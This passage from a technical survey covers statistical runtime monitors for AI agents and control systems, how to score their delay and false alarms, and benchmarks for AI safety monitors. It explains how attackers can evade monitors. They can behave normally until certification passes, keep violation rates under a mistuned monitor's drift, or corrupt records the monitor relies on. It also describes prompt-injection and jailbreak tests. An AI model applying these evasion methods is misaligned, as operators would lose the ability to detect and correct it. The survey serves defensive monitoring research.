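
The baseline assumption about benign data also has to hold. A popular one is exchangeability, which means the order of the benign data carries no information. It avoids any assumption about the scores' distribution, but Xie considers it hard to justify for deployed language models, whose later steps depend on earlier ones. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) goes further and lets the distributions before and after the change both be unknown members of the same class. Such a monitor looks for any change, so either an attack or a harmless software update could set it off.

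### The bound in simulation

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a bound on control systems. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is at least 1 outside the safe region and never rises on average from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the function's starting value. Developers often learn the function from data, so the second condition may fail in deployment. The monitor bets against that condition, and its wealth grows when the function rises. The stake drops to zero when the function has recently been falling, so a long harmless period doesn't use up the wealth before an attack.

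With a false-alarm limit of 5% and 1,000 simulated runs from each of 1,000 starting states, the highest false-alarm rate from any state was 0.9% for one valid certificate and zero for another. For two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% and 79% of the starting states. The theorem already guaranteed that valid certificates would stay within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee any detection, so the detection rates describe only these two systems.

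A further experiment used a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm cut this to 40 at the standard threshold. A threshold that starts lower and rises during the run cut it to 19, but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. Cao and colleagues prove that any preset threshold that falls below 1/α at even one step breaks the original limit for some e-process. Some faults drove the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm.

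An alarm here means that the certificate has failed, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In one system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe region.

### How much harm comes before the alarm

Nobody can bound the detection delay for every attack, but an operator who can count violations can bound how many occur before the alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for a monitor that records after each task whether the agent broke a safety rule. The operator states a reference violation rate p0 that benign use doesn't exceed. The monitor averages likelihood ratios for H alternative violation rates, spread evenly between p0 and 1, where H is the number of tasks in the deployment. When the average reaches 1/α, the agent stops permanently. By Ville's inequality,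 the monitor stops a benign deployment with probability at most α.

The bound on violations follows from the mixture. As long as there is no alarm, the average is below 1/α, so each of the H likelihood ratios is below H/α. One of them belongs to a rate very close to the one that actually occurred, and it would have grown large if violations had been much more frequent than p0. Therefore, in every possible deployment,

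violations − p0 × tasks ≤ √(½H(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p0)/(4p0),

provided H is at least 8. It doesn't matter whether the attacker knows the rule and sees the monitor's current value. The permitted excess grows only slightly faster than the square root of H. With p0 and α both at 5%, it is about 292 violations in 10,000 tasks, or 3% of them.

A monitor built for one fixed alternative has no such bound. If the alternative is a violation rate of 50% and p0 is 5%, each violation adds 2.30 units of evidence and each clean task subtracts 0.64, so the total drifts down whenever the true rate is below 21.8%. The mistuned CUSUM failed in the same way, but the failure is worse here because the total doesn't reset at zero, so the monitor may never recover. An attacker who breaks the rules in 15% of tasks has at least a 59% chance of never being stopped, in which case excess violations grow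 in proportion to the number of tasks. Singh calculated the best possible attack over 100 episodes of a simulated robot task with a reference rate of 22.5%. It achieved 35.2 excess violations against a fixed monitor and 13.7 against the mixture.

Singh also ran both monitors live in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. Before each simulated banking task, a language model acting as the attacker decided whether to plant a hostile instruction. In the monitored runs, it had access to the monitor's exact rule and current value. Each version ran 48 times, with up to 24 tasks per run.

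| Monitor | Runs stopped | Mean tasks completed or attempted | Mean violations | Violations under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.0 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Fixed alternative | 38 of 48 | 16.7 | 4.71 | 5.92 |
| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 12.2 | 3.81 | 5.62 |

The mixture allowed 0.90 fewer violations per run than the fixed monitor, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.35. It did so by stopping runs sooner, since violations per task were slightly higher (0.31 against 0.28). The difference would have been only 0.3 against the best possible attack, as Singh calculated it, so most of the measured advantage depends on this attacker's mistakes. The theorem explains little of the improvement either, because for 24 tasks it permits about 12 excess violations, more than the attacker caused with no monitor.

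Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without attacks, but this didn't test the 5% limit because those runs contained no violations, and without violations the evidence can only fall. Singh has not released the code or the records, so nobody else can check the experiment yet.

On short deployments the mixture can be slightly worse than the fixed monitor. When Singh replayed 48 recorded attacks of four tasks each, the fixed monitor stopped 31 and the mixture stopped 25, though both let through 1.56 of the 2.00 violations per run. If a single violation does irreversible harm, neither monitor is enough, and the operator has to block the action itself.

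### Good behaviour during certification

Many safety assessments end with a decision to deploy. Singh shows that no such assessment can limit what an attacker does afterwards if the attacker can keep the system's behaviour normal until it passes. The assessor then sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so the attacked system passes just as often. Suppose the assessor passes unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and the attack later raises the violation rate from p to v over H unmonitored tasks. The expected number of extra violations is then at least

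H(v − p)(1 − γ).

With 100 tasks, rates of 0 and 50%, and a 95% chance of passing, that is 47.5. A longer or stricter test doesn't reduce this number if clean systems still pass as often. The certificate may be statistically correct about the assessment period, but it doesn't cover a later change. Similarly, a car with an emissions defeat device can pass an accurately measured laboratory test and still pollute on the road.

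In the AgentDojo version of this test, all 48 assessments ended in a pass. Singh then continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once with the attack on and once with it off. The continuations with the attack on had 96 violations in 192 tasks. Those with it off had none in 191 tasks, and the remaining task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks.

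Hiding the moment of certification may not help much. In another experiment, the attacking model saw only a noisy hint before each task, which read "review" 80% of the time during assessment and 20% afterwards. Its stated probability that the assessment was over averaged 0.07 before certification and 0.74 after. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were coin flips. This difference is less certain than the others because some outcomes were missing, and filling them in the least favourable way gives an interval that includes zero. Singh gave the attacker its goal in all these experiments, so they show that the strategy works but not that models adopt it unprompted.

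### When a safe and an unsafe history look the same

Monitoring after deployment avoids this problem only if the monitor's records are reliable. Suppose two logs show whether the access token left the company, and an attacker may control either one. The first log shows an upload and the second doesn't. Either the token left and the attacker altered the second log, or the token stayed and the attacker altered the first. The monitor receives the same record in both cases. If it raises an alarm on that record with probability p, its false-alarm probability is p if the token stayed, and its miss probability is 1 − p if the token left, so the two add up to 1 for any monitor.

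*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version for mobile networks, where a monitor hands control from a learned policy to a trusted fallback when the network approaches overload. Much of the monitor's data comes from handsets that an attacker may own. If the attacker controls q measurement channels, the monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting harmless operation if and only if the remaining channels still determine the network's state after any 2q are removed. The threshold is 2q because, when a safe and an unsafe history differ on only 2q channels, the attacker can alter q of them in each case so that both histories produce the same record. The equivalence assumes that measurements have no random noise and that the attacker can steer the network into the hidden state. Noise doesn't help the monitor, since it affects two identical records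 in the same way.

No error rate describes a monitor when the attack is unknown, because the rate would have to average over safe and unsafe histories, and the attacker decides which of them occurs. Engineers can measure the failure rate of an ordinary sensor that fails 1% of the time and plan for it. But testing this monitor with accidental faults could give a low error rate that has no bearing on a deliberate attack.

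Designers can still choose how a monitor fails. In Al-Eryani's simulation of six network cells, overload began at a load of 1. A monitor that relied on the attacker's preferred explanation of the data never intervened, and the load reached 52.9. A monitor that switched to the fallback as soon as any explanation of the data implied danger kept the peak load at 0.58. However, the attacker could then trigger the fallback at will by driving the network close to the limit, so the safer monitor made the network less available.

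Records that the attacker can't falsify can remove the dilemma. In the same network, three counters that handsets could not falsify were enough to keep the guarantee even if all six handset channels were corrupt. By the same argument, a monitor that reads only an agent's own messages can't tolerate any corruption, because the agent controls all of the monitor's evidence. The proof concerns a simplified linear model of a radio network, but the two-log example doesn't depend on that model. For the coding agent, a server log that the agent can't edit could help more than a better classifier of what the agent writes.

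### Which attacks each guarantee covers

| Statement | Attacks covered | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The false-alarm rate stays below a stated limit | Every attack | The baseline describes benign use |
| Violations before a permanent stop stay below a stated number | Every attack whose violations the monitor counts | The counts are correct and benign use stays below the reference rate |
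| The delay stays below a stated number of steps | A stated class, such as mean shifts of at least 0.4 | The attack belongs to the class and lasts long enough |
| A clean assessment limits later violations | No class that includes dormant attackers | The attacker can't wait, or monitoring continues |
| The monitor catches attacks whose records match benign ones, without false alarms | None | The monitor gets a record the attacker can't control |

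No monitor can guarantee a short delay for every attack, because an attacker can bring the KL divergence as close to zero as they like, and the shortest possible delay then grows without limit. At zero, an alarm is no more likely during an attack than at any other time, so the average wait for one is about as long as the ARL.

Even the false-alarm guarantee covers only benign operation. If an attacker deliberately provokes alarms, they count as true alarms and don't violate the guarantee, but the operator still loses the interrupted work. A low false-alarm rate on benign data therefore doesn't show how often the system will stop when an attacker tries to trigger alarms.

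## Scoring delay and false alarms on recorded data

No theorem bounds the detection delay for every attack, so evaluators measure it on recordings with labeled attacks. The score depends heavily on how evaluators count missed attacks, runs that end early, and alarms that come too late to help.

### Attacks that the monitor misses

Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 recorded attacks, with a mean delay of 5 steps. At the same false-alarm rate, monitor B catches 95 of them, with a mean delay of 12 steps. Because the mean leaves out missed attacks, A scores better on mean delay even though it misses ten times as many attacks as B.

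A better summary is the share of all attacks that each monitor has caught by a given step. The following invented delays match the averages above.

| Steps since onset | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% |
| 20 | 50% | 85% |
| 30 | 50% | 95% |

Missed attacks stay in the denominator, so A's curve stops rising at 50%. Which monitor is better depends on how fast the attack does its damage. In the running example, the coding agent starts uploading the token five actions after onset. A is slightly better against attacks of that speed, but B is far better against an attack that needs 20 steps.

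The idea goes back to *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999), which covered mobile phone fraud among other problems. An early alarm about a stolen account is worth more than a late one, and further alarms about the same account add little. Fawcett and Provost therefore scored alarms by their timeliness and plotted the average score against the false-alarm rate. The table above instead fixes the false-alarm rate and shows the timing in full.

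Real detectors show the same problem with averages. *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors* (Puccetti and Ceccarelli, 2025) tested several algorithms on recorded attacks against a public transport system, with false positives limited to 1% of data points. Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual data without labelled examples, had a mean delay of 2.2 seconds but caught only 17.8% of the attacks. XGBoost, which learns from labelled attacks, averaged 6.8 seconds and caught 50%.

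Nearly all the attacks Isolation Forest caught were floods of one type. It outperformed XGBoost on these floods, catching 73.8% of them after 2.6 seconds, compared with 69% after 12.9 seconds. It caught none of the network scans, while XGBoost caught them all. A different mix of attacks would change both averages, so evaluators should also report results for each attack family.

Counting flagged data points gives different results from counting detected attacks. XGBoost flagged 89% of the data points in those floods but missed 31% of the floods, because the long ones contribute most of the points. It flagged only 35.6% of the points in the scans but caught every scan.

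The recordings also have to preserve the order of events. Many network datasets store one record per connection, and a detector that reads them can't raise an alarm until the connection closes. Similarly, an AI monitor that reads only finished transcripts can't raise an alarm until the transcript ends.

### Runs that end before an alarm

The average run length (ARL) is the mean time to the first false alarm. Averaging only the observed alarm times underestimates it, because this leaves out the many attack-free runs that end before any alarm, and those tend to be the runs in which the first alarm would have come late.

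*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) uses the Kaplan-Meier estimator from medicine. Medical researchers often lose contact with patients who are still alive, and the estimator uses each patient's data up to the last contact. Here, each run is treated as a patient and an alarm as a death. At each step where an alarm occurs, the estimator multiplies its current estimate of the share of runs without an alarm by the fraction of runs still under observation that pass that step without one. The following table applies the estimator to ten invented attack-free runs.

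| Step | Event | Runs observed just before | Estimated share without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 false alarm | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 20 | 3 runs end | 9 | 90% |
| 30 | 1 false alarm | 6 | 90% × 5/6 = 75% |
| 40 | 2 runs end | 5 | 75% |
| 50 | 1 false alarm | 3 | 75% × 2/3 = 50% |
| 100 | 2 runs end | 2 | 50% |

The simple average of the three alarm times is 30 steps. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the area under the curve of the last column:

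10 × 1 + 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.5 = 68 steps.

This is still too low, because half the runs have no alarm by step 100 and the area stops there. If false alarms came at a constant rate, three alarms in 430 observed steps would give an ARL of 143. The Kaplan-Meier estimator does not assume a constant rate.

Runs with attacks also help estimate the ARL, because the estimator can use the steps before onset. For detection delay, the estimator counts steps from onset until the end of the run at the latest, and it excludes runs with an alarm before onset. Subtracting the resulting curve from 100% gives the share of attacks caught by each step after onset, corrected for differences in run length.

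Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting recordings short biases their estimate of the average run length (ARL) downwards by no more than it biases the simple average. The remaining error, which comes from having a limited number of runs, shrinks exponentially as runs are added, provided the recordings are long enough. In simulations with 1,000 recordings of 100 to 1,000 steps, their estimates followed the true ARL more closely than simple averages did. They plot the improvement but don't summarize it in a single number. When no recording was longer than 300 steps, the estimates became unreliable for ARLs of about 300 and above.

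Six detectors were also evaluated on 51,326 recordings from phone motion sensors, ranging from 1 to 54,401 steps long. Simple averages became erratic at high thresholds because few recordings contained an alarm. The new estimates were steadier because they use the same recordings at every threshold. The true average run length (ARL) is unknown for these data, so the results show that the new estimates have less random variation but can't show whether they are less biased.

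The company's coding agents run for 50 actions, so the estimated ARL can't exceed 50 even if the true value is 1,000,000. The same curve still gives the false-alarm rate per run, which is the share of runs with an alarm by action 50.

The method assumes that runs end for reasons unrelated to the time of the next alarm. An attack can break this assumption, for example if the agent stops as soon as it has sent out the token, so that the run ends because the attack succeeded. The estimator then treats the attack as one the monitor might still have caught, which overstates the share caught. An evaluator should count such a run as a miss and use the correction only for recordings that stopped for unrelated reasons.

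### One alarm credited to a whole attack

Researchers in time-series anomaly detection often score each step separately and then apply point adjustment, which counts every step of an attack as correctly flagged if the monitor alarms anywhere within it. This is reasonable in that one alarm is enough to start a response, but it gives an alarm at step 100 the same credit as one at step 1, and it rewards random alarms.

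A monitor that alarms at random on 5% of steps will alarm at least once during a 100-step attack with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains ten such attacks. Counted step by step, the random monitor flags 5% of the attack steps, and 10% of its alarms are correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two shares, is about 7%. Point adjustment counts every step of an attack as flagged if any one of them is, which raises the number of correctly flagged steps from 50 to about 994. The 450 false alarms are unchanged, so the F1 score rises to about 81%.

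Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores could rival published detectors after point adjustment. They proposed crediting a whole anomalous segment only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of it. This rule would penalise a runtime monitor that alarms once and stops the run.

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*, Wu and Keogh (2021) report that some benchmark anomalies are mislabelled and others can be detected with a single line of code. In some datasets, most anomalies also occur near the end of a recording, so a rule that flags the last few points does well.

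Counting an attack as caught after one alarm is fair if the evaluator counts attacks instead of steps and also scores random alarms at the same false-alarm rate. Some results look less impressive after this comparison. The scans in Puccetti and Ceccarelli's data average 1,377 points, so independent random alarms on 1% of points would catch practically every scan, after about 100 points on average, or less than two seconds at the average data rate. XGBoost also caught every scan, but its first alarm came after 10 seconds. It did recognise scans, since it flagged over a third of their points and at most 1% of normal points.

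### Scores that reward early alarms

*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which gives more credit for earlier detection. The benchmark places a window around each labelled anomaly and counts only the first alarm inside it. Credit for that alarm falls along an S-shaped curve, from full at the start of the window to none at the end. Detectors lose points for false alarms and missed windows, with separate sets of weights for users who mainly want to avoid one or the other. A detector that raises no alarms scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

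The windows are centred on the labels, so an alarm exactly at the labelled moment gets only about 85% of the full reward, and an earlier alarm gets more. This makes sense for a machine that shows signs of trouble before it fails, but it rewards false alarms just before an attack with a sharp onset. Window length depends on the length of the recording and its number of anomalies, so the same delay can get different rewards in different recordings.

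A score for botnet detectors, based on data from the Czech Technical University (CTU), gives extra weight to early time windows. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) tested the score on simulated detection strategies. One strategy issued all 16 possible alerts every ten minutes without looking at any data. Only 13% of its alerts were correct by an ordinary count, but its precision under the time-weighted score was 99.9%. The score counts a detected attack again in every later window but counts a false alarm only once.

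A simpler method is a fixed cut-off, which counts an alarm only if it comes within a stated time of onset. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) used a limit of 33 turns to test whether monitors detected changes in task difficulty during 100-turn dialogues with language models. The choice of limit can change the ranking. Of the invented monitors above, A does better with a limit of 5 steps and B with a limit of 10.

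A monitor's start-up period can also determine the result. Şenol's original monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. On synthetic data where accuracy dropped by 0.3 at turn 31, a version without this restriction caught 45% of the drops by turn 33, while the original caught none. Short recordings limit detection further. In simulations, the monitor reached 80% detection within the 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 0.5. Pooling six dialogues made a drop of 0.2 detectable.

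### Whether acting on the alarm helped

Even an early and accurate alarm may be worthless if the response does more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this in RESCUE, which restarts simulated robot episodes from saved checkpoints. They also used the episode logs to compare resetting the robot at every alarm with never intervening. They measured the burden of each policy in resets, counting a successful episode of median length as 0.1 resets.

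The highest false-alarm rate at which resetting pays for itself is

(failures per success × share of failures caught × saving per caught failure) / cost per false alarm.

One monitor alarmed when the robot arm had stopped moving for too long. It caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so each alarm saved 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start the task again. With 0.159 failures per success, the break-even rate is

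0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0% of successful episodes.

The developers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but its actual rate on the test data was 7.25%. It added 0.084 resets per completed task. A monitor that reads the robot policy's internal states had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% at the same 5% target and added about 0.5 resets per task, although it was very good at ranking failed episodes above successful ones.

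Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of accuracy and timing gave 75 verdicts, of which 61 favoured the monitors. When scored by cost, none of the 15 combinations was shown to be better than never intervening. The disagreement between the two kinds of scoring is large, although the counts overlap and so are not independent tests.

Random alarms were too weak a comparison. In 5 of the 15 cases, the monitor did better than random alarms at the same rate. But a version of the stopped-arm monitor with deliberately reversed scores also beat random alarms on all four of its test sets. A rule that ignored the robot and stopped every episode at step 168 did only 0.004 resets worse than never intervening, and far better than the real monitor. An evaluator should therefore include a do-nothing policy and a simple timer as well as random alarms.

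The timer also exposes a flaw in the accuracy measures. Every failure in the data was a timeout at step 220, so episode length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. The stopped-arm monitor ranked a random failure above a random success 97.9% of the time when scored on whole episodes, but only 63.7% of the time when scored on an early part of each episode. Wu and Keogh made a similar complaint about anomalies at the end of recordings.

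The negative result depends on failures being timeouts, which waste time but break nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every true alarm prevented it, the same calculation would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the stopped-arm monitor, at 7.25%, would be worth using. Monitors are also more useful when failures are more frequent. With deliberately weakened robot policies, the monitor of internal states beat never intervening in three of six evaluations. Replacing the reset with a scripted recovery manoeuvre cut the added loss by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main test sets no monitor clearly beat never intervening with either response.

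### One cost for delay, misses and review

A cost-weighted score puts delay, missed attacks, false alarms and human effort into one unit. Iannacone and Bridges designed one in dollars for a planned intrusion-detection contest, and the AI ATAC competitions later used their cost model. Every alert costs $80 to review, whether true or false, and every caught attack costs another $400 to clean up. The detector also pays $150 for each megabyte of data it uses. An attack that lasts t minutes causes a loss of

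$14,800 × 2^(−25/t²).

The loss is under $10 at 1.5 minutes, about $2,160 at 3 minutes and half the maximum at 5 minutes. A missed attack keeps adding to the loss until the one-hour contest ends. The table breaks down the cost of two simulated detectors that both catch all 12 attacks.

| Cost | Low-data detector, delay 1.5 minutes | High-data detector, delay 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | $930 | $3,300 |
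| Review of alerts | $5,200 (65 alerts) | $4,160 (52 alerts) |
| Clean-up | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Losses from attacks | $80 | $0 |
| Total | $11,010 | $12,260 |

The low-data detector is better by $1,250, although it is slower and raises more false alarms. The CTU score ranks the high-data detector higher because the score leaves out the cost of data.

Errors in the assumed prices can change which tool ranks best, even when every tool faces the same prices. Iannacone and Bridges argue that the ranking should stay intact, but in their own example the high-data detector becomes the cheaper one if reviewing an alert costs more than about $176, or if data costs less than about $71 per megabyte. Both changes are plausible. The assumed $80 per alert has half of all alerts going to senior analysts for two hours, while some security teams reported that about 90% do. At 90%, an alert costs $138, and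 if senior analysts also need three hours, it costs about $201. The data price is even less certain. The real estimate was $3.40 per gigabyte, which the designers multiplied by 43,800 to fit a year of attacks into one hour.

Evaluators should therefore report the components of a combined score separately, so that operators can apply their own weights. They should also report the weights at which the ranking changes. If those weights are plausible, the data don't establish which monitor is better.

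### What to state with every score

Readers can interpret a delay or false-alarm figure only if they know five things about it. For the coding agent, a complete report might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Onset rule | The first action after which hostile text is in the agent's context |
| Time unit | Agent actions, with the median number of seconds per action |
| Source of the threshold | Set for 1% false alarms per run on August's attack-free runs; September's runs gave 1.8% |
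| Missed share | 12 of 80 attacks had no alarm before the token left |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for every rate, from resampling whole attack families |

The threshold entry gives both the target false-alarm rate and the actual rate, because a threshold set for 5% can produce 26.5% on new data. Choosing the threshold on the test data would hide that gap.

The intervals should reflect how many independent cases the data contain. Many of the robot episodes were variants of the same ten tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues resampled single episodes, the interval for the stopped-arm monitor's added cost ran from 0.029 to 0.139 resets. When they resampled whole tasks, its upper end doubled to 0.279. Similarly, a hundred rewordings of one hostile instruction may amount to little more than one independent case.

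A result of zero false alarms needs a confidence interval too. If none of n independent attack-free runs raises an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate per run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Şenol gives this limit as 78% for two runs and 22% for twelve. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs without an alarm, and to show that it is below 0.1%, 2,995.

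## Labelled benchmarks for AI monitors and what they found

In most labelled benchmarks for AI monitors, each item is a single prompt, so there is no start of an attack from which to measure detection delay. These benchmarks report only how many attacks a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Some of the clearest measurements of delay come from failures instead of attacks: a language model that starts to invent facts, and a simulated spacecraft that develops a fault.

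### How fast monitors notice invented facts

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* used 2,700 texts written by language models, from the RAGTruth collection. Human annotators had marked invented passages in 943 of the texts, and the onset is the first marked token. For each token, the monitor receives 33 measurements, such as the probability the model assigned to it. All thresholds were set for an average run length (ARL) of 100 tokens on texts without invented facts, which is a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. This limit is loose because a text has about 120 tokens, so about 70% of the clean texts would trigger at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

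| Detector | Mean delay for onsets caught | Onsets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens | 69% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 tokens | 60% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 70% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 76% |

The recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, and the last row adds up its scores with CUSUM. This learned CUSUM is the fastest of the four but catches the fewest onsets, 24%. The boosted trees take six tokens longer but catch 40%. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the text raises the average delay to 56–66 tokens.

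The study estimates the KL divergence between the measurements for true and invented text at 3.5 per token. The theoretical minimum detection delay, log(ARL) divided by this divergence, is therefore about 1.3 tokens. The learned CUSUM takes about nine times as long, even counting only the onsets it catches.

Most of this gap comes from the score, because the recurrent network condenses 33 measurements into one number that carries only 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5. At 0.78, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The study attributes the remaining factor of two to the shortness of the delays, since the formula is accurate only for long ones. Correcting the formula for the correlation between successive scores raises the predicted delay to about 126 tokens, which is far too long, because the alarm comes before that correlation has faded. Rescaling the scores can't recover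 the lost evidence, because the threshold has to be rescaled with them.

More data about each token didn't help either. Comparing each text with five alternative answers from the same model added 0.83 units to the KL divergence but didn't change the average delay. One likely reason is that invented facts change the spread of the measurements more than their average, while a CUSUM on a single score mainly detects changes in the average.

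The learned CUSUM raises an alarm 19.3 tokens sooner than logistic regression, and most of that gain also comes from a better score. Switching to boosted trees, which still score each token separately, reduces the delay by 12.9 tokens. Accumulating their scores with CUSUM reduces it by another 4.5, and the remaining 1.9 are within the margin of error. Developers who want faster alarms should probably improve the score before they refine the detection rule.

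Many onsets may also be missed because invented passages are short. A passage lasts only about 11 tokens on average, roughly as long as the learned CUSUM's delay, whereas the theory assumes that the change continues until the alarm. False alarms seem to reduce detections too. The learned CUSUM caught only 19% of onsets at an ARL of 50 tokens, compared with 32% at an ARL of 200, presumably because an alarm before the onset ends monitoring of that text.

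The minimum of 1.3 tokens is a rough figure. A different estimate of the KL divergence gives 1.6 tokens, and neither estimate accounts for dependence between successive tokens, which would raise the minimum further.

### Why the best-ranked detector alarmed late

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a trained program lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The detectors learned normal behaviour from 30 fault-free runs and then monitored 20 runs with each of nine faults. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault always starts at step 166.

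Five of the faults are edits to a finished recording, such as adding noise to the sensor readings, setting some of them to zero or replacing them with readings from a few steps earlier. The other four act on the simulation while it runs. One makes an engine command stick, and another makes every movement of the spacecraft larger than it should be. These four need a live simulation because an edited recording would leave out the program's reactions to them.

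The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen score from the faulty period is higher than a randomly chosen clean score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the monitor performs at the threshold the operator uses.

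| Detector | AUROC | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state (PEDM) | 0.874 | 271.9 steps |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 steps |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 108.9 steps |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 steps |

PEDM learns to predict the spacecraft's next state from its current state and the program's action, and its score is the prediction error. It had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors but also the longest delay from onset to alarm. A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time from onset to the end of the run, so PEDM's long delay implies that it often raised no alarm.

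PEDM was slow to raise an alarm because its threshold was the largest prediction error in a held-out set of clean data, and a single odd moment in that data can make the threshold very high. During a fault, PEDM's errors were usually larger than the clean errors from the same steps, which is enough for a high AUROC, but they stayed below the threshold until late in the run. When movements were too large, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to alarm. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but took 27 steps.

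However, the detectors ran at different false-alarm rates, so the table doesn't show that PEDM is slow. Most of the others set their threshold at a high percentile of the clean scores, which allows more false alarms than setting it at the maximum. Short delays can also be misleading, since CUSUM alarmed in about half the time PEDM took but separated faulty from clean steps no better than guessing (AUROC 0.495). A fair comparison of speed would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, as the study of invented facts did.

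The fixed start time of the fault and its strength also affect the results. Because the fault always starts at step 166, a timer that raises an alarm at that step would have no delay, and only its false alarms on clean runs would reveal the problem. Mittag and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in one detector whose scores rise during any run, faulty or not. Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared the faulty period with the whole run before it, but 0.539 when they compared it with the same steps of clean runs. When they increased the size of the excess movements from mild to severe, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927.

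### Benchmarks for commercial safeguards

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early benchmark design that took unknown failures into account, with three groups of tests. Tests of established failures reuse existing datasets, such as datasets of toxic messages. Tests of emerging failures cover newly discovered problems, and third parties would keep some of these tests private to estimate how well a monitor handles problems its developers didn't know about. Next-generation tests cover agents and multi-agent systems, for which almost no monitors existed at the time.

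The 2024 paper implemented only one of these tests, from the next-generation group. An agent played text adventure games in 200 runs, half of them under a hidden instruction to behave as unethically as possible. A simple monitor had to identify those runs. After 80 steps, its average precision over all thresholds was 0.97, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The instruction applied from the first step, so 80 steps is slow by the standards of most agent tasks. Dorn and colleagues also found that the harm done depended heavily on the game, because some games offer few harmless choices.

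The successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), drops agents and focuses on products that companies can deploy now. It compares 33 monitors from 17 developers. Some are small, purpose-built classifiers, and others are general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. The benchmark reports the share of harmful items caught, the false-alarm rate, the cost, and the latency, which is the time a monitor needs to judge one text. It does not measure detection delay, because these texts have no onset.

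For plainly harmful requests, the two kinds of monitor are about equally accurate. The classifier Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false alarms, and the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms. The classifier was faster, taking 0.19 seconds per request compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b. If the coding agent in the running example had to wait for a check before each of its 50 actions, the classifier would add about 10 seconds to a run and gpt-oss-120b would add 36.

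The zero false alarms come from only 300 harmless requests, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The company with 100,000 agent actions a day needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 780,000 for half of its alarms to be real. A benchmark this small can rule out bad monitors, but it can't show that a monitor meets that requirement.

Results differed for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The median false-alarm rate on such requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. This comparison depends on the definition of an attack. Waibl and colleagues count these requests as harmless, whereas an operator who wants to hear about every attempted jailbreak would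 count many of the alarms as correct.

Detection rates also varied by attack technique. When the harmful words were drawn as pictures made of text characters, the median monitor caught 11.6% of the attacks.

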